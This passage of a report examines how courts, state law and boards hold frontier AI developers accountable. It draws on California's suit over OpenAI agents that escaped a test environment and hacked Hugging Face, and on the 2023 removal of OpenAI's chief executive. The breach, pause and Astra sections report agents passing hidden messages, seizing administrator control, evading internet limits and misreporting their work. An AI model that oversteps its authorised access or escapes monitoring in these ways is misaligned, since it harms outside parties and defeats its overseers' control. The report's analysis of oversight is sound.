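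Plaintiffs also struggle because courts treat taking bad business risks differently from breaking the law. In 2009 a Delaware judge refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to foresee the bank's losses on risky mortgages. The closest precedent for AI is probably the SolarWinds case. Hackers put malicious code into the company's software in 2020 and reached thousands of its customers. Stockholders alleged that the full board had heard nothing about cybersecurity for about two years before the attack. The court accepted that cybersecurity was central to the business but dismissed the suit in 2022, because the directors had assigned the subject to committees and the plaintiffs had not alleged that the company broke any law.

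Until recently a developer could have made the same defence, because no American statute required it to follow its own safety framework. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow theirs. A director who knows that the company is disregarding its framework may therefore know that it is breaking the law, and the business judgment rule doesn't protect a director who knowingly allows that.

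### How stockholders get evidence

An oversight claim belongs to the company, so a stockholder brings it on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Before she can question anyone under oath, she must usually explain, with specific facts, why the current directors can't be trusted to decide whether to sue.

Stockholders find those facts by asking to inspect the company's records under section 220 of the Delaware Code, as the plaintiffs did at Blue Bell and Boeing. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed this right. Stockholders can now generally see board minutes, papers that went to the board and certain other formal documents, but seldom emails or text messages. They can still learn from the minutes that a board never discussed safety, but will find it harder to discover that an executive misled directors in private messages.

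The same reform made it easier for controlling stockholders to do business with their own companies. If a founder wants the company he controls to buy another of his businesses, he can now avoid close court review by getting approval from either independent directors or the unaffiliated stockholders. Previously he needed both, and he still does to take the company private. The new law counts anyone entitled to choose most of the directors as a controlling stockholder, which presumably includes the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust. These rules concern financial dealings and have little direct effect on safety.

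Texas is stricter with stockholders. Since 2025, it has let listed companies bar anyone who holds less than 3% of the stock from suing on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake would cost $30 billion.

### Who can enforce a public mission

Section 365 of the Delaware Code makes a public benefit corporation's balancing duty easy to satisfy. The directors' decision has to be informed, free of conflicts, and one that at least one person of sound judgment would approve. This standard is close to the business judgment rule.

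Under section 367, stockholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth of stock if that is less. Anthropic's listing therefore greatly lowered the threshold. At an unlisted company worth $500 billion, 2% is $10 billion, but a medium-sized pension fund can easily hold $2 million of stock in a listed one. A stockholder needs only one share to bring an ordinary oversight claim in Delaware.

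Directors are unlikely to have to pay anything even if a suit over balancing succeeds. The statute does not treat a failure to balance as bad faith or disloyalty unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the company's certificate provides otherwise. PBCs must report to their stockholders at least every two years on how they have promoted the public benefit, but the statute doesn't require them to publish the report or have an outsider check it.

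Stockholders are poorly suited to protecting everyone else, because most would sooner sue over a delay that cost them money than over a model released too early. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the people who guard the missions of OpenAI and Anthropic as "agents without principals". It notes that any fiduciary duties these guardians owe don't stop them from putting the mission ahead of profit.

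OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, and if everyone could sue to enforce it, lawsuits would take up most of the Foundation's time. States avoid this problem by making the attorney general responsible for supervising charities. The attorneys general of Delaware and California share that responsibility for the OpenAI Foundation.

Other people can mostly only ask an attorney general to act. Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* describes the campaign group's second letter urging California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate OpenAI's nonprofit status, which he was not obliged to do. Elon Musk, an early donor, went to court himself but lost because he had sued too late.

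An attorney general can get results without a trial, as Bonta did when he negotiated the memorandum on OpenAI's restructuring. But he is an elected politician with many other charities to supervise, and he chooses which cases his staff spend time on.

### What a customer can do

A customer can't sue a developer's directors for neglecting duties they owe to the company. A hospital group that wants an AI assistant, for example, could buy a share of Anthropic and sue as a stockholder, but only over conduct after the purchase, and Anthropic would receive any damages.

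The hospital's best claim is usually for breach of contract. If the developer promised to delete patient notes after thirty days and didn't, the hospital has to prove the promise, the breach and its loss, but not that anyone lied. But the contract may cap the damages at far less than the harm.

A claim for fraudulent misrepresentation does concern honesty, and executives can be personally liable for their own lies. The hospital must prove that someone made a false statement of fact, knowing it was false or not caring whether it was true, and that the hospital reasonably relied on it and lost something as a result. Courts treat "we take safety seriously" as sales talk, so it is much more useful to have a factual claim in writing, such as "We tested this model against hidden instructions in documents."

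Consumer-protection law gives state officials wider powers. California's unfair competition law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The attorney general can sue under it without showing that any customer lost money, while a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. Anyone can complain to the attorney general or to the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, but neither has to pursue the complaint.

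States have begun to use these laws against OpenAI, and one has named its chief executive. Florida sued the company and Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, among other claims (PPC Land, 2026). The state seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and its Attorney General wants to hold Altman personally liable for harm from allegedly reckless and wilful conduct. Florida still has to prove these allegations. In response to state lawsuits about ChatGPT's effects on users, OpenAI said that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model.

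### California's rules on false statements

SB 53 is the closest of these laws to a rule about AI developers' honesty. It applies most fully to "large" frontier developers, which have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), these developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within thirty days.

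The law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Both conditions must be met, so an executive who sincerely repeats a claim he should have checked may still put the company in breach.

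"Catastrophic" here covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, through weapons, certain crimes by an unsupervised model, or a model's escape from control. The ban probably wouldn't cover a lie about the accuracy of discharge letters or the deletion of patient notes, so the hospital would have to rely on its contract or on older laws.

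Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the removal as far as they safely can. They must also keep the full version for five years, which an investigator could compare with the public one.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of the minimum revenue for a developer to count as "large". A single penalty would hardly hurt such a company, but a public finding that its executives had misled people about a catastrophic risk might hurt it.

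An attorney general needs someone to report that a statement is false, so SB 53 bans developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. It also bans contracts that prevent such reports. These employees can go to the attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors or a colleague with authority to investigate. They can sue if the company retaliates, and recover their lawyers' fees if they win.

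The protection covers employees whose work is assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies and weakening the safeguards. An engineer outside the safety teams who sees a falsified test result may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The list of people employees can report to also leaves out journalists and customers.

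Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and share them at least quarterly with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This could matter a good deal in an oversight case, because directors who regularly receive warnings from someone other than the chief executive can't easily claim that they weren't told.

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting at frontier developers, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

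### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta does not appear to have collected a penalty under SB 53 yet. His largest case against a frontier developer relies on older law. On 16 November 2026 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial company over an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it tested its models in secure, closely monitored environments, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

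OpenAI disputes this account. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), company spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major developer has identified. He pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports published since the incident.

The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been with the state. Bonta served a subpoena in September. He says the company replied with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, and refused to give details of every incident it knows about. OpenAI denies stonewalling, according to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. It says it has briefed his office several times and has found no other incident as severe. If a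 court resolves this dispute, customers may learn more about the integrity of OpenAI's leaders from it than from the dispute about the hack itself, because integrity includes openness with those entitled to information.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Those older laws let Bonta ask a judge to order changes at the company, whereas SB 53 mainly provides for penalties. The hack may also have fallen outside SB 53's incident-reporting rules. These mostly concern deaths, injuries and very large losses, but they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, so this is arguable. OpenAI has asked California to amend the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

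Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand documents from the other before trial. If OpenAI and the state settle early, customers may never see most of those documents.

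## When boards used their power: OpenAI in 2023 and the decisions of 2026

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used a board's strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back and most of the directors had left. The board and its safety committee have since had less dramatic occasions to act, including several in 2026, when the company's agents broke into another business and executives repeatedly stopped training or releasing models.

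### Five days in November 2023

At the time, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole company. Three directors had left earlier in 2023 and the others hadn't agreed on replacements, so only six remained. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University.

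According to *OpenAI #16*, thezvi's commentary on a New Yorker profile of Altman, Sutskever had compiled some seventy pages of internal messages to show why Altman and Brockman shouldn't run the company. He sent them as disappearing messages because he feared how Altman would react. Sutskever and the three outside directors held four of the board's six votes, the smallest possible majority.

On Friday 17 November, Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, getting ready to watch a Formula 1 race. On a video call, Sutskever told him that the board had fired him and was about to announce it. Altman asked how he could help, according to 凤凰网's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese article about the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI.

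The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that they had lost confidence in him. They gave no examples. They wrote at greater length about Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom they made interim chief executive (*Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*). They also removed Brockman as chair but asked him to stay as an employee. He resigned that evening. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but its executives learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

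On Saturday, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff that the board had acted because of a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance or anything to do with the company's finances or safety. Investors pressed the directors to bring Altman back. Altman had set up what he later called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco. He told the New Yorker that his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day.

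Altman went to OpenAI's office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. Murati had sided with him by then, so the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. They had also reportedly approached Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who declined. Just before midnight in California, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group.

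By Monday morning about 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. More than 700 of the roughly 770 staff eventually signed. Murati had earlier told the board about problems with Altman's management, but she was the first to sign, according to 凤凰网. Sutskever signed too, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

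Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, and D'Angelo stayed on a new board of three. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an independent investigation. Microsoft soon received a non-voting observer seat. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale completed the investigation.

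### How staff and a supplier overruled the board

Nobody went to court to overturn the dismissal, and the directors could legally have stood by it. Even after Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were three of the four remaining directors. The nonprofit had no stockholders who could vote them out.

But they would have been in charge of a company with hardly any staff. OpenAI couldn't have stopped its employees from leaving, and California courts won't enforce most contracts that bar workers from joining a competitor.

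Seven hundred people could change jobs together because Microsoft offered to hire them all at once, which no employer can normally do. Microsoft promised to match their pay. It also ran the data centres where OpenAI trained its models and had rights to use OpenAI's existing technology. Nadella said that week that Microsoft could carry on the work if OpenAI disappeared.

OpenAI's employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the valuation at the start of the year. The crisis put that sale in doubt.

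For an engineer who had hoped to sell $2 million of stock, signing the letter made sense whatever she expected the directors to do, even if she believed that Altman had misled them. If the directors won, the sale might collapse and her stock might lose much of its value. If they gave in, she could sell, and if they refused and the company emptied, Microsoft would hire her. Once most of her colleagues had signed, she had even less reason to hold out.

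So the letter is poor evidence of what the staff thought about Altman's honesty. Many of them surely admired him, and some were angry with directors who wouldn't explain themselves. According to *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, Toner explained the letter in a 2024 podcast interview by saying staff had heard that either Altman would return with full control and a new board or OpenAI would be destroyed.

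The directors also came under legal pressure. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) describes an interview in which Toner said a company lawyer tried to intimidate her. She told The Wall Street Journal that he had claimed the directors would breach their fiduciary duties if they didn't resign and the company fell apart, but she disagreed.

Toner was probably right about the law, because a nonprofit board may in principle let a company fail if that serves the nonprofit's mission. But if the staff had regrouped inside Microsoft, which had rights to the same technology, they would have continued building the same models for a company with no duty to put humanity first. The directors could have kept control of OpenAI without advancing its mission.

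### Why the dismissal failed

People who blame OpenAI's structure can point out that the founders gave the directors power over appointments but left staff with a large stake in the share price and one supplier with nearly all the computing power. A board in that position can dismiss a chief executive only if the people who could leave accept the decision.

Better legal drafting wouldn't have solved this problem, since no charter can make employees stay. To solve it, the founders would have had to buy computing power from several suppliers or pay people in ways that depended less on the company's value, either of which would probably have slowed OpenAI down. The board still had some power. It kept Altman from returning as a director for four months, retained D'Angelo, and obtained an investigation that Altman had to accept.

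Others say the directors prepared poorly. *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* reports that they had talked for weeks without a leak, so they had time to consult lawyers, write clear statements and ask the executives who had complained to go on the record. They should also have expected Altman to fight. Shear, whom they chose as chief executive, reportedly threatened to leave unless they could show him evidence for their decision.

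Toner defended the secrecy in the 2024 interview, saying that if Altman had suspected anything, he would have done all he could to undermine the board before it voted. She added that staff were afraid to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against critics.

Her defence explains why Microsoft and most of the staff heard so late. It doesn't explain nearly as well why the directors still gave no examples in public over the next four days, when Altman already knew. They may have been protecting the executives who had complained to them, which would be a decent reason. But employees then had to choose between trusting Altman, whom they knew, and believing an accusation that nobody would explain.

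The two explanations fit together, because the directors' silence hurt them far more than it would have hurt a board that did not need the staff's consent. A full explanation might have kept a few hundred people from signing, but it may not have been enough, since the share sale and Microsoft's offer would have remained.

### Whether the directors were right about Altman

The board may also have failed because it was wrong. In *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, Marcus, a frequent critic of OpenAI, wrote that the technology journalist Kara Swisher thought the directors were clumsy and had no legitimate reason to question Altman's candour. Marcus replied that all the evidence since then had supported the board.

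Explaining in 2024 why the board had fired Altman, Toner said directors learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She also said that Altman hadn't told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about safety processes (Transformer, *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*).

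According to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was to strengthen OpenAI*, Altman also criticised Toner for co-writing a paper that praised Anthropic for delaying its chatbot. He allegedly met other directors one by one to get her removed, pitting their statements against each other.

OpenAI has answered some of this. It said that Altman's ownership of the fund was temporary and that he made no money from it. Taylor, the new chair, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. OpenAI's staff also regarded ChatGPT as a modest research preview of technology that was mostly available already, so an honest executive might not have thought its launch worth a board meeting.

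Toner later described the launch in milder terms, telling the Swiss broadcaster SRF in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI* that it showed how quickly companies under competitive pressure make decisions. She said the board dismissed Altman because the directors weren't getting the information they needed to do their job and could no longer trust him to provide it.

That reason can be a good one without proof of a particular lie. Directors can't supervise a company if they can't rely on the chief executive's reports, whether he is deceiving them or is just careless. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that the later review found a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. The directors had announced roughly the same thing, though some people take the finding as a vindication of Altman.

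How far Altman misled the board is still disputed, although Toner and McCauley told a court in 2026 that his truthfulness had worried them. Neither the staff's revolt nor OpenAI's commercial success since then can settle the question.

### Delays that nobody announced

When directors on OpenAI's commercial board decide on safety and security, they may now consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, explains that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained this commitment in 2025.

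The best evidence that the Safety and Security Committee uses its power comes from its chair, Zico Kolter. In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit, he testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. On many other occasions, he said, its requests for more information before its final review had delayed the release. He said nobody at the company had pushed back.

OpenAI's published procedure doesn't require the committee's approval, but Kolter's mention of a final review suggests that in practice at least some models reach the committee before release. Kolter has an interest in presenting his committee as effective, but he was under oath and OpenAI's records could have contradicted him. The public still doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee.

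### The breach of Hugging Face

Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, staff had several chances to stop them. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI described what they saw and decided:

- In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving one another messages on a shared server and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff on call traced the activity to a test of hacking skills and advised that they didn't need to stop it, a decision that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlighted.
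- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

The agents were back on the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

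No public record shows whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about these warnings. It seems unlikely that its members understood them. Directors would normally hear about such things through the leaders responsible for responding to incidents, and OpenAI wrote that in early July even those leaders hadn't grasped the significance of the agents' messages.

More is known about the committee's role after the breach. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was reviewing the breach with the committee's oversight and regularly briefing the committee on new controls, which slowed its research. The technical report a month later described the committee's role only in general terms and reported no decision by it. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a model's bad behaviour and who may stop a test, but its description of those rules doesn't specify when directors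 must be told.

The committee's power to halt a release was also of little use here, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the hacking. The committee also has a contractual right to approve some of the company's safety decisions, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether that right covers an internal test.

Even with a clear right, the committee would need people to tell it what was happening. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. At the Musk trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a grantmaking organisation and the commercial company as the part that ensures safety. He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to play down the committee's job.

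Some employees who could have informed the committee have since left. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that around the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety organisation, two of whom had worked on investigating the breach. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR, an outside research firm that examined the incident.

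OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and did not link the dismissals to METR or the breach. Korbak said a manager had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. The company has also reportedly disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among other senior staff (Engadget, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). Any part the committee had in either decision does not appear to be public.

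### The pauses and the shelved model

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training and testing, partly because of the breach and partly because its next model, GPT-6 Astra, seemed close to a critical level of hacking ability. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In September it again paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past its internet controls, the Press Trust of India reported.

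OpenAI announced these pauses as the company's decisions. Whether the committee demanded them, approved them or heard about them afterwards isn't publicly known.

The committee would also have had little to measure the August safeguards against. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not yet specify protections for a model at the critical level, and Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising them. Without a written standard, directors can ask whether improvised safeguards are good enough, but they can't check whether executives have complied.

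In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The news came out the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, so the decision was probably expensive.

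Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the "seemingly unilateral" decision but argued that no private company should be making it. An executive gave the public explanation, and nothing in it suggests the committee was involved. This is only weak evidence that the committee did nothing, since its two formal requests for delay became public only because Kolter had to testify.

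Anthropic also had incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. There seems to be no public account of what the board's safety and risk committee or the Long-Term Benefit Trust did about the pause.

### Stopping a model and removing a leader

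A board can stop a model more easily than it can remove a chief executive. A delay costs employees a little money and leaves the leader they chose to work for in place, so they have no reason to threaten to resign. That may be why Kolter met no resistance.

His committee has still not faced a hard test in public, and it is not known to have blocked a model that Altman insisted on releasing. Until a developer's executives want to take a risk, outsiders cannot tell whether they are cautious by choice or because the committee requires it. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has used its authority, which would help outsiders judge where the caution comes from.

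Removing a chief executive may have become harder since 2023. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI was valued at $852 billion by the time of the Musk trial, about ten times its valuation in the share sale that the 2023 crisis endangered. Employees with stock therefore have more to lose from a fight over who runs the company. But OpenAI now buys computing power from several suppliers, so Microsoft would have less power to decide the outcome.

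Customers add to the pressure. A hospital that depends on an AI assistant wants a board willing to dismiss a dishonest chief executive, but it also wants uninterrupted service. These aims conflicted in November 2023, when a hospital that called OpenAI to ask for stability would have helped Altman, whether or not it trusted him.

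## What other companies and statistical studies show about boards

OpenAI's directors failed to remove Altman in 2023, but one failure can't show whether the board's design was bad or the directors were unlucky. Fried and Reiter, two legal scholars at Harvard, looked for companies that took investors' money but let self-appointed directors overrule the investors for the sake of a social mission. They know of only three: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Economists have studied many more ordinary boards, but few companies in their samples resemble a frontier developer.

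### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it with openly progressive politics. When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an unusual board that would protect the company's progressive character. Unilever filled two of the eleven seats, and independent directors held the other nine. The independent directors elected their own successors, and only a majority of them could remove one.

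Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The independent directors were responsible for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and could block any use of the trademark that they reasonably thought would damage it. For about twenty years the two sides settled their arguments in private. According to the directors, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory after they objected.

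In July 2021 the directors of Ben & Jerry's decided not to renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. They objected to sales in the West Bank, and Israeli law required Zinger to sell there if he sold elsewhere. Unilever opposed the decision. The chief executive added a promise to the public announcement, against the directors' wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement.

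At least half a dozen American states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and Zinger, whose licence the directors had tried to let run out, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by permanently giving him the rights to the business in Israel and the territories.

Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because, in their view, the directors hurt the investors and also defeated their own mission, as the directors understood it. The evidence that they defeated the mission is better than the evidence that they hurt investors. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it published disappointing results in the same weeks, and the press report that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall attributed it to rising commodity prices.

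The directors did win some concessions in a settlement later in 2022. Unilever promised to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and to pay $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups. The directors sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had broken these promises, which Unilever denied.

In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which removed the board's chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The former directors have asked a court to let them challenge the changes. If the changes stand, Magnum will have used a bylaw amendment to remove directors it was not supposed to be able to remove.

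Fried and Reiter treat OpenAI in 2023 as the second case of "double trouble", because the board's dismissal of Altman put investors' money at risk and ended with him back in charge and several safety-minded researchers leaving. This parallel is looser, since nobody knows whether those researchers would have stayed if the board had not dismissed him, and Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may have had reasons other than safety.

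Two bad outcomes among three companies is a tiny sample, and Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted a respectable two decades before it broke down. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. That doesn't make the analysis wrong, but it is relevant when weighing the paper's harsh judgment of the directors.

### Companies whose mission needs the profits

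Defenders of mission control often point to two large companies that have operated under it without much trouble. A charitable trust holds roughly 80% of the votes at Hershey, the chocolate maker, and a foundation appoints most of the stockholder-elected directors at Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company. In both cases, self-appointed people control a business with public investors.

Fried and Reiter attribute the difference to what the money is for. Hershey's trustees need the company's profits to fund a school, so they would breach their duty by appointing directors who put other goals ahead of profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation mostly funds medical research and charitable work, which also depend on the company's success. The OpenAI Foundation exists to ensure that very capable AI benefits humanity, which could require it to stop a profitable product.

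Hershey's trustees are safe partners for investors because both want the company to profit. The lesson for customers is almost the reverse, because the same interest in profit would make the trustees poor guards against a lucrative product that harmed outsiders. The OpenAI Foundation is partly in the same position, since its 26% stake gives its directors more to spend on good causes when the business does well.

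Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's present directors will act as the board did in 2023. Rivals have caught up, so holding back one developer would do the public less good, and the directors know that engineers can take a cancelled project elsewhere. Fried and Reiter worry more about the distant future, because nobody can predict who will be on the board in twenty years. Investors other than the OpenAI Foundation could do little about a board they disliked. Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation may remove up to a third of the commercial company's directors in any twelve-month period, but the Foundation chooses the replacements.

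### Anthropic's override before and after the listing

Fried and Reiter call Anthropic's failsafe, which lets a large enough majority of stockholders overrule the trustees, a "kill switch". They think it lowers the risk of a conflict like the one at Ben & Jerry's, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid picking reckless fights. It also weakens the trustees, making them more likely to give in when they should resist.

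The two scholars expect investors not to use the switch if humanity were really in danger, partly for fear of public criticism. This seems optimistic, because trustees would most need protection when the danger was uncertain and the cost of delay was obvious. An investor could then sincerely believe that the trustees were being unreasonable.

The paper describes a second restraint. Under the company's certificate at the time, some board decisions needed either the consent of a director chosen by investors or the approval of 61% of the directors. The Trust's four directors made up 57% of the seven-member board, so they couldn't approve those decisions alone. By October 2026 the certificate no longer contained that rule, according to loops, although an unpublished agreement with investors may preserve something like it.

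The bigger change, which came with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed almost six months after the paper appeared, was that the founders received a fixed 50.1% of the general vote. Fried and Reiter had noted that the founders, each with slightly less than 2% of the equity, might refuse to join other investors in using the switch, but they expected further share sales to dilute the founders and weaken this obstacle. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, citing CNBC, adds that the votes don't depend on how much of the company the founders own and that new shares won't dilute them.

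If the override counts ordinary votes, outside investors can no longer use it by themselves, because together they hold less than half of those votes. The trust agreement may count votes differently, but if thezvi's reading of the prospectus is right, control of the override has passed from the investors to the founders and employees.

Investors would then lose their protection against trustees who overreach, unless the founders agreed with the investors. The trustees would have less reason to fear a fund manager angry about a costly delay and more reason to fear the executives they supervise. For a customer who worries about those executives' honesty, this is worse than the arrangement in the paper, because the trustees would be most at risk when they turned against a founder.

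### Directors who do too little

Most critics of mission control have the opposite worry, that directors will give in to commercial pressure. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described how this could happen at a listed company and called it "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company because he plans to raise profits by polluting. A small stockholder may dislike pollution, but her few shares won't decide the outcome, so she sells. Directors who want to keep control expect this and start polluting before any bidder arrives.

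*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adapts the idea to developers that had no public stockholders when the chapter was published. At these companies, the pressure comes from what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own stock and whom the company can't easily replace. An engineer paid only a salary would want a stable employer, because she could lose her job over a risky product and wouldn't share in its profits. If she also owns stock, she does share in the profits, and she has little to lose from the gamble because other developers would quickly hire her if the product failed.

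Young companies pay in stock because they have little cash and banks won't lend to them. They also have to keep raising money from investors, who can set conditions each time. SoftBank made new funding conditional on the removal of OpenAI's cap on profits, according to Fried and Reiter. Anthropic is richer than most start-ups. It has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand, by thezvi's reading of the prospectus, but it has also committed to buying about $800 billion of computing power. Trustees who blocked a lucrative model would reduce the revenue available to pay for that computing power.

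The chapter considers paying staff in shares that depend on safety targets, but whoever measured safety would control everyone's pay. A three-year award also can't penalise an engineer for harm that appears after ten years. Another idea is debt that turns into stock if the founders abandon the mission. This would punish existing owners for the change, but few investors would want to buy such debt.

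According to Fried and Reiter, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was one of the Trust's four directors in April 2026, so the trustees had given an executive a seat meant to provide independent supervision. This fits the worry about weak guardians. By October, loops listed her among the directors whom the common stockholders elect.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes that drift toward profit "may still be inevitable", but other facts count against this. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, The Straits Times reported, which should weaken their personal interest in profit. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has twice formally asked for a delay. Drift seems to put real pressure on both companies, but the evidence so far doesn't show that directors are unable to resist it.

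The two worries are also compatible, because directors may spend years accepting small compromises that each seem too minor to fight over, until the only responses left are a public break or a dismissal.

### How often boards dismiss chief executives

Large American companies dismiss about 2% of their chief executives each year, according to Lucian Taylor's *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010). Taylor built a model in which directors learn about a chief executive's ability from the company's profits and replace him when the expected gain exceeds the cost. He then asked how high that cost would have to be to produce so few dismissals.

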